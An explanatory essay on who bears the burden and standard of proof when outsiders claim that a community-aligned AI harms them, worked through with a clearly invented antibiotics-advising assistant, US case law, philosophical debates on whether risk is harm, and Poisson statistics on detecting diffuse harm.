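# Who must prove what when outsiders say a community's AI harms them

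## What is in dispute, and what do burden and standard of proof mean?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have mostly trained each model to follow one set of standards for all users. Some researchers now want to fit systems to smaller groups, so that a religious congregation, a region or a patients' association could have an assistant that reflects its outlook. A *community's AI* is a system for use by a group smaller than the whole society, with values and limits that come from that group. *Outsiders* are people the AI may affect who do not belong to the group and had no say in its AI.

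When outsiders say that a community's AI harms them and the harm is hard to show, a court or regulator has to rule on thin evidence. The ruling may depend less on that evidence than on two rules that predate the dispute. The burden of proof determines which side has to prove its case, and the standard of proof determines how convincing the proof must be.

### Aligning an AI to a community

Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, present community-level alignment as a "middle ground". They argue that one model for everybody tends to push minority norms aside, while a separate model for each person costs too much and has too little data. They built a test of how well existing models align with communities, with 12,149 items from 6,919 communities on Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums. In the simplest task, a model receives a profile of a forum, a query and about four candidate replies,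 and must pick the reply the forum's members preferred. The best of the 17 models picked correctly 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell further for forums with few subscribers. The models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better, but the pattern matters here because small communities are the most likely to end up with an AI that misreads their values.

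In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and compared the replies they preferred with those of 21 models. When a user writes about struggling with a loss, for instance, some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. The models' English replies clustered around secular and self-expressive values and matched only 41% of the human preferences. Standard training could not fix this, because people cannot choose a reply that no model has offered them. The team therefore prompted a model to write four replies with different values, and used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset of 233,319 human comparisons.

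Neither project deals with a community that governs itself. Lin and Wei work with forums, and Zhang and colleagues with samples of five national populations. *Positive Alignment* (2026) comes closer by proposing that online communities set up governance councils to adjust the strictness, personality and "normative boundaries" of the AI agents in their spaces, much as volunteer moderators run a forum today. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the technical means. It encodes each safety rule as a few learned tokens that an operator can add to a request or leave out, depending on the user group or region. The best version on an eight-billion-parameter model refused at least 99.8% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, and wrongly refused between 1.8% and 4.3% of the others. But the tokens add refusals to a model that is already cautious, so a community that wants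 its AI to be less cautious than the ordinary product would need another method.

Another question is whose values count as the "community's values". *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), which describes a way to learn a group's norms from what its members accept, warns that acceptance reflects active participants and moderators, and may encode the views of whoever holds power in the group. It also lists amplifying harmful norms as a serious risk. A claim to autonomy made on a community's behalf is weaker if half its members would disown what its AI does.

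### Harm to outsiders as the limit

Hardly anyone in this literature wants the freedom to be unlimited. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls for more discussion of "desirable customization bounds", and other writers most often propose harm to third parties as the bound. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) argues that an assistant may promote its user's interests and values so long as it avoids harming or endangering other people. The paper likens this to John Stuart Mill's harm principle of 1859, which holds that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others.

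Their reason for drawing the line there is practical as well as moral. People with different values will not agree on one scale for ranking every outcome. They do not need to where an AI has little effect on anyone else, because each party can run its own system without losing much. Disagreement becomes dangerous only when a system does substantial harm to people outside the arrangement, which economists call a negative externality. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that aligning an agent with a single actor takes no account of such harm. The harm limit therefore explains why a community may run its own AI and marks where that permission ends.

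Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, think this gives groups too much room. They would let group values operate only above a "non-negotiable floor" of competence, pursued within the bounds of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Their main evidence is that many widely held values are not harmless. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and ask how a faithfully localised AI should handle that. Their floor would settle some disputes without any proof of harm to outsiders, since an AI that states falsehoods falls below it regardless of who is hurt. It would not settle all of them, as the following case shows.

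### The antibiotics example

This case and all its numbers are invented. A community of 40,000 people believes in self-treatment. It runs a health assistant that follows this belief and recommends antibiotics freely. Bacteria that survive a course of antibiotics can multiply and pass to other people, and 400,000 outsiders live nearby. Doctors would expect 80 drug-resistant infections a year among these outsiders. The outsiders say the true figure is now 96, and they blame the assistant. They concede that other communities, and ordinary doctors who prescribe too readily, also contribute. They add that bacteria may become resistant to a last-resort drug if the practice continues.

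This complaint combines three different ones. The rise from 80 to 96 is a claim of *probabilistic harm*, an increase in the chance of injury where nobody can say which injuries it caused. An outsider's yearly risk has gone from 20 in 100,000 to 24 in 100,000. If the outsiders are right, 16 of the 96 patients would have stayed well without the assistant, but no doctor can find out by testing a patient whether she is one of the 16. The rise may also be chance variation, which is a matter for statistical tests. The concession about doctors and other communities makes the complaint one of *cumulative harm*, where many contributions produce the damage together and each may be negligible alone. The worry about the last-resort drug concerns a *not-yet-realised harm*, an injury that somebody predicts but that has not occurred. *Diffuse harm* is harm spread over so many people or causes that it is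 hard to trace to one source; it may be probabilistic, cumulative or both.

Kazeev and Phan's floor helps the outsiders if the assistant tells its users that antibiotics cure colds, because that is false and anyone can object to it without counting infections. Suppose instead that the assistant describes the drugs accurately, mentions resistance, obeys the local law on prescriptions and leaves the choice to the user, as the community thinks right. It seems to pass on accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The outsiders' remaining complaint is that the assistant makes them ill, and somebody has to prove or disprove that.

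### Two burdens and a presumption

For a long time lawyers used "burden of proof" for two different duties. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) traces this history and separates the two. The *burden of production* is the duty to bring enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider an issue. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A Massachusetts court explained in 1833 that once the side with the burden of persuasion has made a case that would succeed if unanswered, the burden of production passes to the opponent, but the burden of persuasion does not move.

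Suppose the outsiders bear both burdens. They lose at once if they bring only a suspicion. If they bring hospital counts and signs that antibiotic use in the community has risen, the community has to answer, perhaps with the assistant's logs, or risk losing. If it does answer and the two sides' evidence is then evenly balanced, the outsiders lose.

The evidence in a real case can be evenly balanced, as it was in both claims joined in *Greenwich Collieries*. Andrew Ondecko, who had worked as a coal miner for 31 years, claimed benefits for black lung disease. Michael Santoro had injured his back and neck at work, was diagnosed with nerve cancer within a few months and died soon afterwards. His widow claimed that the injury had disabled him and caused his death. In each claim the administrative judge awarded benefits because the U.S. Department of Labor followed what it called the "true doubt"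 rule, under which the claimant wins when the evidence is evenly balanced.

The Supreme Court struck the rule down by six votes to three, based on its reading of a statute rather than on any unfairness to employers. Under that statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, the side that asks for an order has the burden of proof unless another statute provides otherwise, and the Court took "burden of proof" to mean the burden of persuasion. When Santoro's claim went back for a fresh decision, the evidence was again found to be at best evenly balanced, but this time his widow lost because the rule for ties had changed. The Court's reasoning also implies that a legislature could write the opposite rule for some class of cases.

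A *presumption*, a gentler device, is a fact that the decision-maker treats as true until the other side brings evidence against it. Ondecko's judge used one to link his disease to his work. If a miner with black lung had spent at least ten years in the mines, she had to presume that the mines had caused it. A legislature could similarly have courts presume that an assistant that freely recommends antibiotics contributes to resistant infections nearby. The community would then have to produce evidence against that presumption, but it would not necessarily have to persuade the court, because a presumption can shift the burden of production without shifting the burden of persuasion. The presumptions in the statute behind the Santoro claim work this way.

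### Three standards

The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be before the side with the burden wins. The U.S. Supreme Court described three standards in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). *Preponderance of the evidence*, the ordinary civil standard, requires that the claim be more likely true than not, and the two sides share the risk of a mistake about equally. *Proof beyond reasonable doubt*, the criminal standard, puts almost all of that risk on the state. *Clear and convincing evidence* lies between the two and has no official percentage. American courts use it where more than money is at stake, for example in deportation and in some cases of alleged fraud.

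*Addington* resembles the antibiotics dispute because it depended on a prediction. Texas wanted to confine Frank Addington indefinitely based on the opinion of two psychiatrists, who told the jury that he was probably dangerous. Addington admitted that he was mentally ill but disputed their prediction. The Court held that preponderance was too weak a standard for taking away someone's liberty. It also declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, reasoning that psychiatry is too uncertain ever to supply it and that the state would therefore be unable to commit even people who badly needed care. When nobody can meet a standard, the side with the burden of proof always loses, and predictions of drug resistance could run into the same difficulty.

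It is less clear how much the labels influence real decisions. The Court admitted that it knew of no directly relevant studies, and guessed that jurors understand the middle standard least well. The choice of standard clearly mattered in at least one case, *In re Winship* (1970). Justice Harlan noted in his separate opinion that the juvenile court judge had said he was convinced by a preponderance of the evidence, but not beyond a reasonable doubt, that the boy had stolen $112 from a pocketbook.

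The antibiotics example shows how burden and standard work together. In it, a regulator assigns a probability to the claim that the assistant is causing extra infections. The table gives her ruling under four rules, with "clear and convincing" set at 75% for illustration only.

| Her belief that the assistant causes harm | Outsiders must prove harm, by preponderance | Outsiders must prove harm, by clear and convincing evidence | Community must prove no harm, by preponderance | Community must prove no harm, by clear and convincing evidence |
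|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Restrict |
| 50% | Leave alone | Leave alone | Restrict | Restrict |
| 60% | Restrict | Leave alone | Restrict | Restrict |
| 80% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

Shifting the burden changes the ruling only in the 50% row under preponderance, but everywhere between 25% and 75% under the higher standard, because neither side can produce clear and convincing proof in that range. Arguments about who should bear the burden therefore mean little unless the speaker also names a standard.

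Ties like the one in the 50% row don't require exactly balanced evidence, because real regulators don't measure their confidence to the decimal. The outsiders' epidemiologist attributes the 16 extra infections to the assistant, the community's epidemiologist attributes them to careless doctors and an unlucky year, both are competent, and the regulator has no good reason to prefer either. On the same file, she restricts the assistant if the community bears the burden of persuasion and lets it carry on as before if the outsiders bear it. Diffuse harm seems likely to produce many files of this kind, and the Department of Labor presumably had a rule for ties because they kept turning up.

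### Two ways to be wrong

The regulator may be wrong whether or not she restricts the AI. *Wrongful restriction* is the error of restricting a community's AI that was harmless. In the example, 40,000 people lose an assistant built on a belief that matters to them, and the infections continue because something else was causing them. *Missed harm* is the error of leaving a harmful AI unrestricted. In the example, 16 more outsiders a year then fall ill, and the last-resort drug may also fail. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but moving the burden or raising the standard reduces one only by increasing the other. Harlan described the choice of a standard as an assessment of the comparative social costs of factual mistakes, and those costs can be put into a formula.

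Most people think a wrongful conviction is a worse mistake than a wrongful acquittal. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Winship* called the reasonable-doubt standard a prime instrument for reducing the risk of convictions that rest on factual error. In *Addington*, the Court weighed one man's liberty against a state's interests and concluded that he should not bear an equal share of the risk of error. The two errors are harder to compare in the antibiotics case because people on both sides have a great deal to lose. One error is also easier to see than the other. A community that loses its assistant knows what it has lost and will complain. The 16 outsiders do not know that they are the ones affected, and if the damage is to a drug that still works today, they may not fall ill for years. A decision-maker who learns from complaints will therefore hear far more about wrongful restrictions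 than about missed harms.

### Why the answers come by analogy

No research paper appears to address who must prove what when outsiders say that a community's AI harms them, though it is harder to be sure that no court or statute does. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and partly because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. A community that sets its own system's values adds another party to that list.

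Most of what we can say about the burden therefore comes by analogy, and the analogies are imperfect. Ondecko sought compensation for an illness from an industry he had worked in for three decades, whereas the outsiders never had anything to do with the assistant. Addington was an individual facing the state. The community in the antibiotics example is a group claiming a right to govern itself, and its opponents are private people who might reasonably answer that they never agreed to bear the harm.

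## Does a risk, a small contribution or a future harm count as harm?

The outsiders must specify their claim before anyone can decide who must prove it. Suppose the outsiders in the antibiotics example are right that the assistant caused 16 of their 96 infections. One infected patient sues, claiming that the assistant injured her. Nothing distinguishes her from the other 95, so the chance that she is one of the 16 is one in six. Under the preponderance standard she loses, and so does every other patient who brings the same claim. Shifting the burden of proof to the community does not change the result, because the community can use the same figures to show a five-in-six chance that the assistant did not injure her. That exceeds even the 75% mark used earlier for clear and convincing evidence.

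Suppose she claims instead that the assistant raised her risk of infection. According to the same figures, this is as true of her neighbours who stayed well as it is of her. The outsiders can also claim as a group that the assistant injures about 16 of them a year. The hospital counts support both of these claims, even though they defeat the first one. The group's claim concerns people who really are ill, although nobody can name them.

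Courts have made some exceptions, such as awarding a patient damages for a lost chance of recovery or dividing damages among manufacturers by market share. But *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) cites many authorities who treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The outsiders therefore need to know whether a raised risk counts as harm.

### A risk that never comes true

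Philosophers call a risk "pure" when the feared injury never happens and the person never learns of the danger. One example is an outsider whose risk rose by 4 in 100,000 but who stayed healthy all year and had never heard of the assistant. Most writers in this debate use the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a person's interests, meaning the things they have a stake in, such as their health.

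Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and that frustrating their preference to avoid a chance of injury leaves them worse off. On her view, the assistant harmed the healthy outsider and nearly 400,000 others. John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) appeals to autonomy, which he thinks requires a range of acceptable options. Someone who lays a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even from people who never go that way. The assistant did not clearly take any option from the healthy outsider, since an extra risk of one in 25,000 does not make it unsafe to ride a bus or visit a friend. Oberdiek's account fits the worry about the last-resort drug better. If that drug stopped working, surgery would become a more dangerous option for everybody, including people who never need surgery.

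Stephen Perry denies that a risk of harm is itself a harm. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), he distinguishes core interests, such as not being injured, from second-order interests that exist only because of the core ones, such as other people not exposing us to injury. He argues that setting back only a second-order interest is not harm unless someone gives a moral argument for ranking it with the core ones. He admits that he relies partly on a strong intuition. In *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, Placani (2017) objects that Perry assumes his conclusion, because some risks do set back a core interest in dignity. For example, the target of a failed murder attempt has suffered a grave insult even if she never finds out. But Placani limits her argument to people who impose a risk because they want the injury to happen. The community wants to cure its members, so her account does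 not help the outsiders.

Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, attacks the argument from preferences with the case of a man who wants snow only so that he can ski. It snows, but he never skis, so the snow has done him no good. Likewise, the healthy outsider dislikes the extra risk only because she does not want to be ill, and she is not ill. Bowen also argues against every version of the thesis that risk is a harm in itself. One person faces a 50% chance of an electric shock and another a 25% chance, and both receive the shock. If the thesis is true, the first person has suffered more, yet their injuries are the same. Finkelstein answers that once the injury occurs, it absorbs the harm of the risk. Bowen replies that if the shock counts as 100 and the two risks as 50 and 25, the shock makes the first person worse off by only 50 and the second by 75, which is no less strange.

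Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, asks how a probability could interfere with anybody's interests. If the probability is somebody's degree of belief, it exists only in that person's head. To test whether a probability that is a fact about the world could do so, he imagines a lottery machine with twenty balls that fires a gun at a man on a bench if number 13 comes up. A perfect predictor, who knows every prior cause, foresees that 13 will not come up. Somebody looking after the man's interests who knew this would pay nothing to have the machine removed, so the risk itself was not harming him.

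Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, answers that an objective probability is the best judgement anyone could possibly make from all the relevant facts. That makes it a feature of the world, much like temperature, that can affect a person's safety without her knowing. If a perfect predictor is possible and is sure that number 13 will stay in the machine, the probability was zero and the man was never at risk, so Rowe's case doesn't count against the thesis. This may rescue the thesis, but it creates a problem for the outsiders. If an ideal reasoner could have traced every bacterium, the healthy outsider's probability of infection was also zero, and she has no grounds for complaint. A regulator cannot know that probability anyway. She has only group rates, and a Jotwell review of Oberdiek's book points out that the number changes enormously with how one describes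 the risk. For example, the yearly rate among outsiders who spend time in hospital could differ greatly from the average of 24 in 100,000.

Zhou argues in *Undesirably risky affairs* against the claim that risk is not harm, but describes it as the dominant view. The dominant view seems right for the healthy outsider, because she lost nothing that year that she or anyone else could identify.

### Why restriction does not depend on the answer

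That conclusion helps the community less than it might hope. Perry himself thinks people can have a right against certain risks, because enforcing such a right generally protects the core interest behind it. In Bowen's opening case, a woman plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The chamber is empty and the housemate sleeps on, but the woman clearly wasn't free to do it. So the healthy outsider may have no claim to compensation and still have a good claim that the assistant should change. The 16 who fell ill were harmed under every account of harm.

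The group claim is probably the better one to bring for another reason. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) argues that frequentist risk, meaning the rate of injury in a group, is not a harm to the individual, and that American regulators have no good basis for organising their work around it. If he is right, "each of us faces another 4 in 100,000" is a weak complaint. "Sixteen more of us fall ill" uses the same arithmetic but avoids his objection, because it counts sick people.

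Legal scholars disagree about whether civil courts should go further and allow suits over risk alone. In *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, Scheuerman examines suits over defective products that have not yet injured the buyer, an issue on which American courts are split. She concludes that risk alone sets back no interest and that neither efficiency nor justice supports making anyone pay for it. Adar and Ronen Perry would let people sue over unreasonable risk before any injury. They argue that if tort law aims to prevent unacceptable risks, it makes little sense to wait until someone is hurt and then use the damages to deter others.

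John Stuart Mill's harm principle concerns restricting conduct rather than paying for harm. In *On Liberty* Mill allowed society to step in where there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public. In the same passage he said society should put up with conduct that breaches no specific duty to the public and causes no "perceptible hurt to any assignable individual" other than the person himself. The outsiders could quote the first remark, since a definite risk to the public is enough. The community could quote the second, since nobody can assign the 16 infections to particular people. Mill drew this line with drunkards and spendthrifts in mind, and his word "definite" leaves the question of proof open.

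Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), starts from a presumption in favour of liberty and treats harm to others as a good reason for overriding it. He argues that the graver the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be before the state may restrict the conduct. He also counts the value of the conduct, so a useful activity may run risks that a pointless one may not. On this approach, a small chance of losing the last-resort drug could weigh more than the 16 infections, but the community could insist that the assistant's value to its 40,000 members also be counted. Feinberg's rules set out what the regulator should weigh once she has a probability, but not what she should do when the two sides' experts give her different ones.

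### One share among many

Feinberg's term for cumulative harm is *accumulative harm*. Kernohan (1995), in *Rights against Polluters*, illustrates it with car exhaust. No single car emits enough to hurt anyone, but a city full of them makes the air unhealthy. If the harm principle covered only acts that are harmful on their own, the state could not restrict any of the drivers.

In an earlier article, published in 1993, Kernohan argued that this reading of the harm principle is too narrow, and that the principle should allow the state to restrict contributions to an accumulative harm even when each contribution is harmless alone. But in the 1995 article he argues that the leading theories of individual rights cannot justify protection against pollution that is both public and accumulative. That suggests the outsiders should turn to a regulator before bringing a private suit.

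The best-known case of harm through tiny contributions comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly raises the electric current on all of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one press makes, but after a thousand presses all of them are in agony. Parfit concluded that an act that harms no one by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), denied that such a case is possible. He argued that if no press ever changed how a victim felt, the victim would feel the same after a thousand presses as after none. Some press must therefore make a difference, and each torturer has a chance of making that press. Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that this does not follow, because pain may turn into agony without any sharp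 step, just as grains of sand become a heap. In that case, no torturer can assume there is a chance that their press was decisive.

How much of this applies to the community depends on whose conduct the regulator looks at. Sixteen infections a year among 40,000 members is one for every 2,500. A member with a sore throat can say with some plausibility that his tablets made no difference, and Kagan and Nefsky would disagree about how to answer him. The community as a whole cannot say this, because running a single AI turns thousands of small choices into one fairly large one. It sets the assistant's values once, that setting shapes the advice to every member, and if the outsiders are right about the numbers, 16 people fall ill each year as a result. The community's share of the harm could still be as slight as one torturer's in the case of the last-resort drug, because resistance to it may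 build up across a whole country.

The last reply is that everybody else is doing it too. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, a 1927 Wisconsin case that Perry discusses, two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Feinberg's test of harm asks whether the victim is worse off than if the defendant had not acted. By that test neither fire-setter harmed the owner, since the other fire would have done the same damage. Perry finds this unacceptable and instead compares the owner's position with what it was before the fire. The court said that the railway would owe nothing if the other fire was natural, but must pay in full if another wrongdoer had set it. By that reasoning, the community could not excuse itself by pointing to careless doctors.

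*Kingston* is an imperfect guide here, because each fire was enough by itself to cause the damage, whereas resistance may need the doctors and the assistant together. It also does not follow that the community should answer for all of the harm. For pollution, Feinberg proposed that the legislature set a tolerable total and divide it fairly, so that a polluter does wrong by exceeding its share. No such allocation exists for antibiotic advice by AI systems, and until one does, the community can fairly ask why it should cut back first. Kahn (2024) argues in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* that contributors to such harms have duties before anyone organises them, including a duty to help bring about collective action. She writes about individuals, but a community with a council and a budget seems better placed to do this than a single driver. It seems justified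 to blame the community for its own share and for refusing to join a fair scheme, but not for all 96 infections.

According to *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, some interpreters of Mill think society may interfere with conduct whenever doing so prevents harm to others, even if the conduct doesn't cause that harm. The outsiders would then have to prove that restricting the assistant would reduce infections, but not how much it contributed to last year's. They might fail if, for instance, members would buy antibiotics elsewhere. This reading is also unfair to small communities, since the state could restrict a blameless one merely because it was the easiest to restrict.

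### When an American court will hear about the future

In United States federal courts, a claimant who fears an injury must establish *standing* before the court considers anything else. She bears the burden of showing that the injury is concrete and either actual or imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a court order could put it right.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied a demanding test for future harm in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, some of whom they spoke to for their work. The Court held by five votes to four that they lacked standing to sue because the threatened injury was not "certainly impending". For that injury to occur, the government would have to target their contacts, use this law rather than another, get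 approval from a special court, succeed in the interception, and pick up the claimants' own words. Some claimants had spent money on travel to avoid the telephone, but the majority held that people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a hypothetical danger. It also held that the government did not have to disprove their standing by revealing whom it was watching. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the interception very likely and pointed out that courts often hear cases about injuries that are merely probable. The majority conceded in a footnote that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough.

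The worry about the last-resort drug also depends on a chain of events. Members must go on following the assistant's advice, bacteria among them must become resistant, the bacteria must reach the outsiders, an outsider must fall ill, and no other drug must work. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole chain has about a 33% chance, so the injury is unlikely even though each step is likely. A one-in-three chance of losing a last-resort drug would still alarm a health authority, which suggests that "certainly impending", taken literally, is the wrong test for a grave harm. The remark about disclosure would also count against the outsiders, since the community holds the assistant's logs.

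*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) treats claims for money differently from claims for an order to stop. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. A car dealer refused to sell to one of them, Sergio Ramirez, who represented a class of 8,185 people. The company had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that these people could recover damages for those reports. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no business had seen it during the period in question. The Court said they could not recover damages for a risk that had not materialised, and compared them to a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. A person at risk may still ask for an order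 to prevent the harm if the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial.

The result is close to Perry's position. The healthy outsider gets no damages for the past year's risk, but a court may hear her claim about next year's. The Court left room for people whose exposure to a risk causes a separate injury, such as emotional harm, though it did not decide when that would be enough. In philosophy, *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) draws a similar distinction between the claim that risk is itself a harm and the claim that it is harmful through its consequences. An outsider who knows about the assistant and loses sleep over it might therefore have a case that a neighbour who doesn't know about it lacks. Both decisions bind only the federal courts. State courts set their own rules on standing, and a regulator acting under a statute does not have to have been harmed itself.

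### Two meanings of "speculative"

People who oppose claims like the outsiders' often call them speculative, which can mean either that the harm has not happened yet or that the evidence for it is poor. No one doubts that influenza will kill some people next year, even though those deaths have not happened yet. But the evidence that the assistant caused last year's 16 infections may be thin.

When the majority in *Clapper* objected to a "speculative chain of possibilities", it ran together two meanings of "speculative": poorly evidenced, and still in the future. The interceptions lay in the future, and the claimants had little evidence of them because the programme was secret. A claimant can answer an objection to weak evidence with better evidence, and the ordinary rules on burden and standard of proof already cover the case where she has none. But if future harm does not count, no evidence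 will help her until someone is hurt. Courts do not apply that second rule consistently. Frank Addington's dangerousness was also a prediction, and the Supreme Court let Texas confine people on such predictions if the state could prove them by clear and convincing evidence. An outsider who fears for the last-resort drug can reasonably ask for the same treatment, with a standard her prediction has to meet and a chance to meet it before the drug fails.

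## What can evidence show about a diffuse harm?

The outsiders' best claim is that the assistant makes about 16 of them ill each year, and the obvious evidence for it is the hospitals' count of drug-resistant infections. That count would vary from year to year even if the assistant had no effect. The outsiders therefore have to show that a rise is too big to be chance, while the community, if it wants to prove safety, has to rule out the possibility that a chance drop has offset a real increase.

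The calculations below generously assume that doctors know exactly how many infections to expect each year without the assistant (80) and that infections are independent, so one patient's illness does not make anyone else's more likely. Counts of this kind follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the expected number. For 80 that is about 9, so with a harmless assistant the count would fall between 71 and 89 in about seven years out of ten.

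### Two tests of the same count

A scientist testing for an effect usually starts from the hypothesis that there is none. By convention, she rejects it only if results at least as extreme as hers would occur less than 5% of the time without an effect. Adelman (2004), in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle*, notes that using such tests means presuming an activity is benign until it is proven harmful.

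To meet the 5% level in a single year, the outsiders need at least 96 infections. If the assistant were harmless, a count that high would occur about 4% of the time. Their count of 96 is just enough. But even if the assistant really raises the expected number to 96, the actual count reaches 96 in only about half of all years. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size the *power* of a test, and here it is 51%. With three years of data, the outsiders need 267 infections, compared with the 240 expected if the assistant is harmless. They would then detect the same 20% rise about nine times in ten, but by that time the assistant would have made 48 people ill.

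Adelman offers *equivalence testing* to environmentalists who object to the usual presumption. The test reverses that presumption by starting from the hypothesis that the assistant does harm, and the community must produce a count that would be rare if that were true. No count can prove that the increase is exactly zero, so somebody has to choose a tolerable increase. If the community must show that any increase is below 10%, it must record 72 or fewer infections, well below the 80 doctors expect anyway. A completely harmless assistant would pass the test in about one year in five.

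The table gives the chance of each result in a single year.

| Result | Assistant is harmless (80 expected) | Assistant adds 10% (88 expected) | Assistant adds 20% (96 expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 or more: outsiders prove an increase | 4% | 21% | 51% |
| 73 to 95: neither side can prove its case | 75% | 74% | 48% |
| 72 or fewer: community proves the increase is below 10% | 20% | 5% | 1% |

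In the middle row, the side with the burden of proof loses. Detecting a real 10% rise is about as hard for the outsiders as ruling out a nonexistent one is for the community. The tolerance also matters a great deal. If the community only had to rule out a 20% increase, a harmless assistant would pass about half the time. With the 10% tolerance, a harmless assistant would need about eleven years of data to pass nine times in ten.

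Ecologists have the same trouble with large field experiments. Dixon (1998), in *Assessing effect and no effect with equivalence tests*, explains that such experiments have few repetitions, because each is expensive, and a lot of random variation, so researchers using the usual test tend to conclude "no effect" even when there is a moderate one. The antibiotics dispute involves one community and one assistant, with no repetitions. A failure to find harm is therefore weak evidence of safety. Adelman borrows an analogy in which someone searches a messy garage quickly, doesn't find the pliers, and concludes they aren't there.

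There are no failures of the last-resort drug to count yet. Even if it had a 20% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 50% chance of lasting three years.

### When infections cluster

Resistant bacteria spread from person to person, so the assumption of independence is false. One patient on a ward may infect several others, so the 96 cases represent fewer separate events. Suppose this clustering doubles the variance of the yearly count. The outsiders would then need roughly 102 infections, and would detect a real 20% rise only about one year in three. The community would need about 66 infections or fewer, and a harmless assistant would pass about one year in seven. If the outsiders' expert ignored the clustering and kept the threshold at 96, the outsiders would wrongly win against a harmless assistant about one year in nine.

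The baseline is also uncertain. If 80 is just last year's count, luck affected that number too, and the outsiders would need more than 100 infections to show a significant rise.

Even a count of 120 would rule out only chance, not careless doctors or other communities as the cause. Missouri faced a similar problem in *Missouri v. Illinois* (1906), when it blamed Chicago's sewage for typhoid that had other possible sources. To connect the rise with the assistant, the outsiders need other comparisons. They could check whether infections rose soon after the launch, whether they rose more than in a similar district without such an assistant, and whether bacteria from outsiders match strains found among members.

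### Statistical significance is not a standard of proof

A significance test gives the chance of seeing such a count if the assistant is harmless, but a court must decide how likely it is that the assistant does harm, given the count. A 5% significance level is therefore not 95% certainty of harm, though Adelman points out that a U.S. appeals court read it that way in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). He quotes the legal scholar David Kaye, who likened treating one probability as the other to looking for the shortest way from Oxford to Cambridge on a map of London. The confusion is tempting because, as Barnes notes in *Too Many Probabilities*, lawyers new to statistics want to believe that science simply demands more proof than the law.

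A regulator can answer the legal question only if she has some view of how likely harm is before she sees the count. Suppose she thinks the expected number is equally likely to be 80 or 96. Under the first two assumptions above, any count of 88 or more makes harm more likely than not, and a count of 96 makes it about 82% likely. If she restricted the assistant at 88 or more, she would catch a real 20% rise in about four years out of five and wrongly restrict a harmless assistant in about one year out of five. Mistakes would then fall almost equally on the two sides, as the preponderance standard intends. A court that insists on statistical significance therefore requires more than a preponderance from the outsiders, perhaps without realising it.

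But the answer depends heavily on her starting estimate. If she had thought harm just 20% likely before seeing the count, 96 infections would raise her estimate to only 53%. The two sides would then argue about her starting estimate, and the hospital count would not help them resolve that.

### Sixteen injuries and no winning patient

Even if the outsiders prove that the assistant increases infections, each patient's own claim fails because the chance that the assistant caused her infection is about one in six. Epidemiologists calculate that chance from the *relative risk*, the rate of disease with the exposure divided by the rate without it. Here the relative risk is 96 divided by 80, or 1.2. The probability that the exposure caused a given case is the relative risk minus one, divided by the relative risk. That is 0.2 divided by 1.2, or about 17%.

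The result passes 50% only when the relative risk is above two, which in the example would require more than 160 infections a year. American courts adopted this arithmetic as a rule of thumb. The 1994 edition of a federal reference manual for judges, quoted on the legal blog Tortini, called a relative risk greater than 2.0 the threshold for concluding that an agent more likely than not caused a person's disease. The same blog's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists decisions that follow the rule. In one, a case about breast implants, the court thought a relative risk of 1.24 for a marker of disease was "not worth serious consideration". A court would presumably give the assistant's relative risk of 1.2 no more weight.

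Under the rule, a small difference in relative risk can change the outcome for every patient. At a relative risk of 1.9, there would be 152 infections, 72 of them due to the assistant, and every patient would lose. At 2.1, there would be 168 infections, and every patient could win, including the 80 who would have fallen ill anyway.

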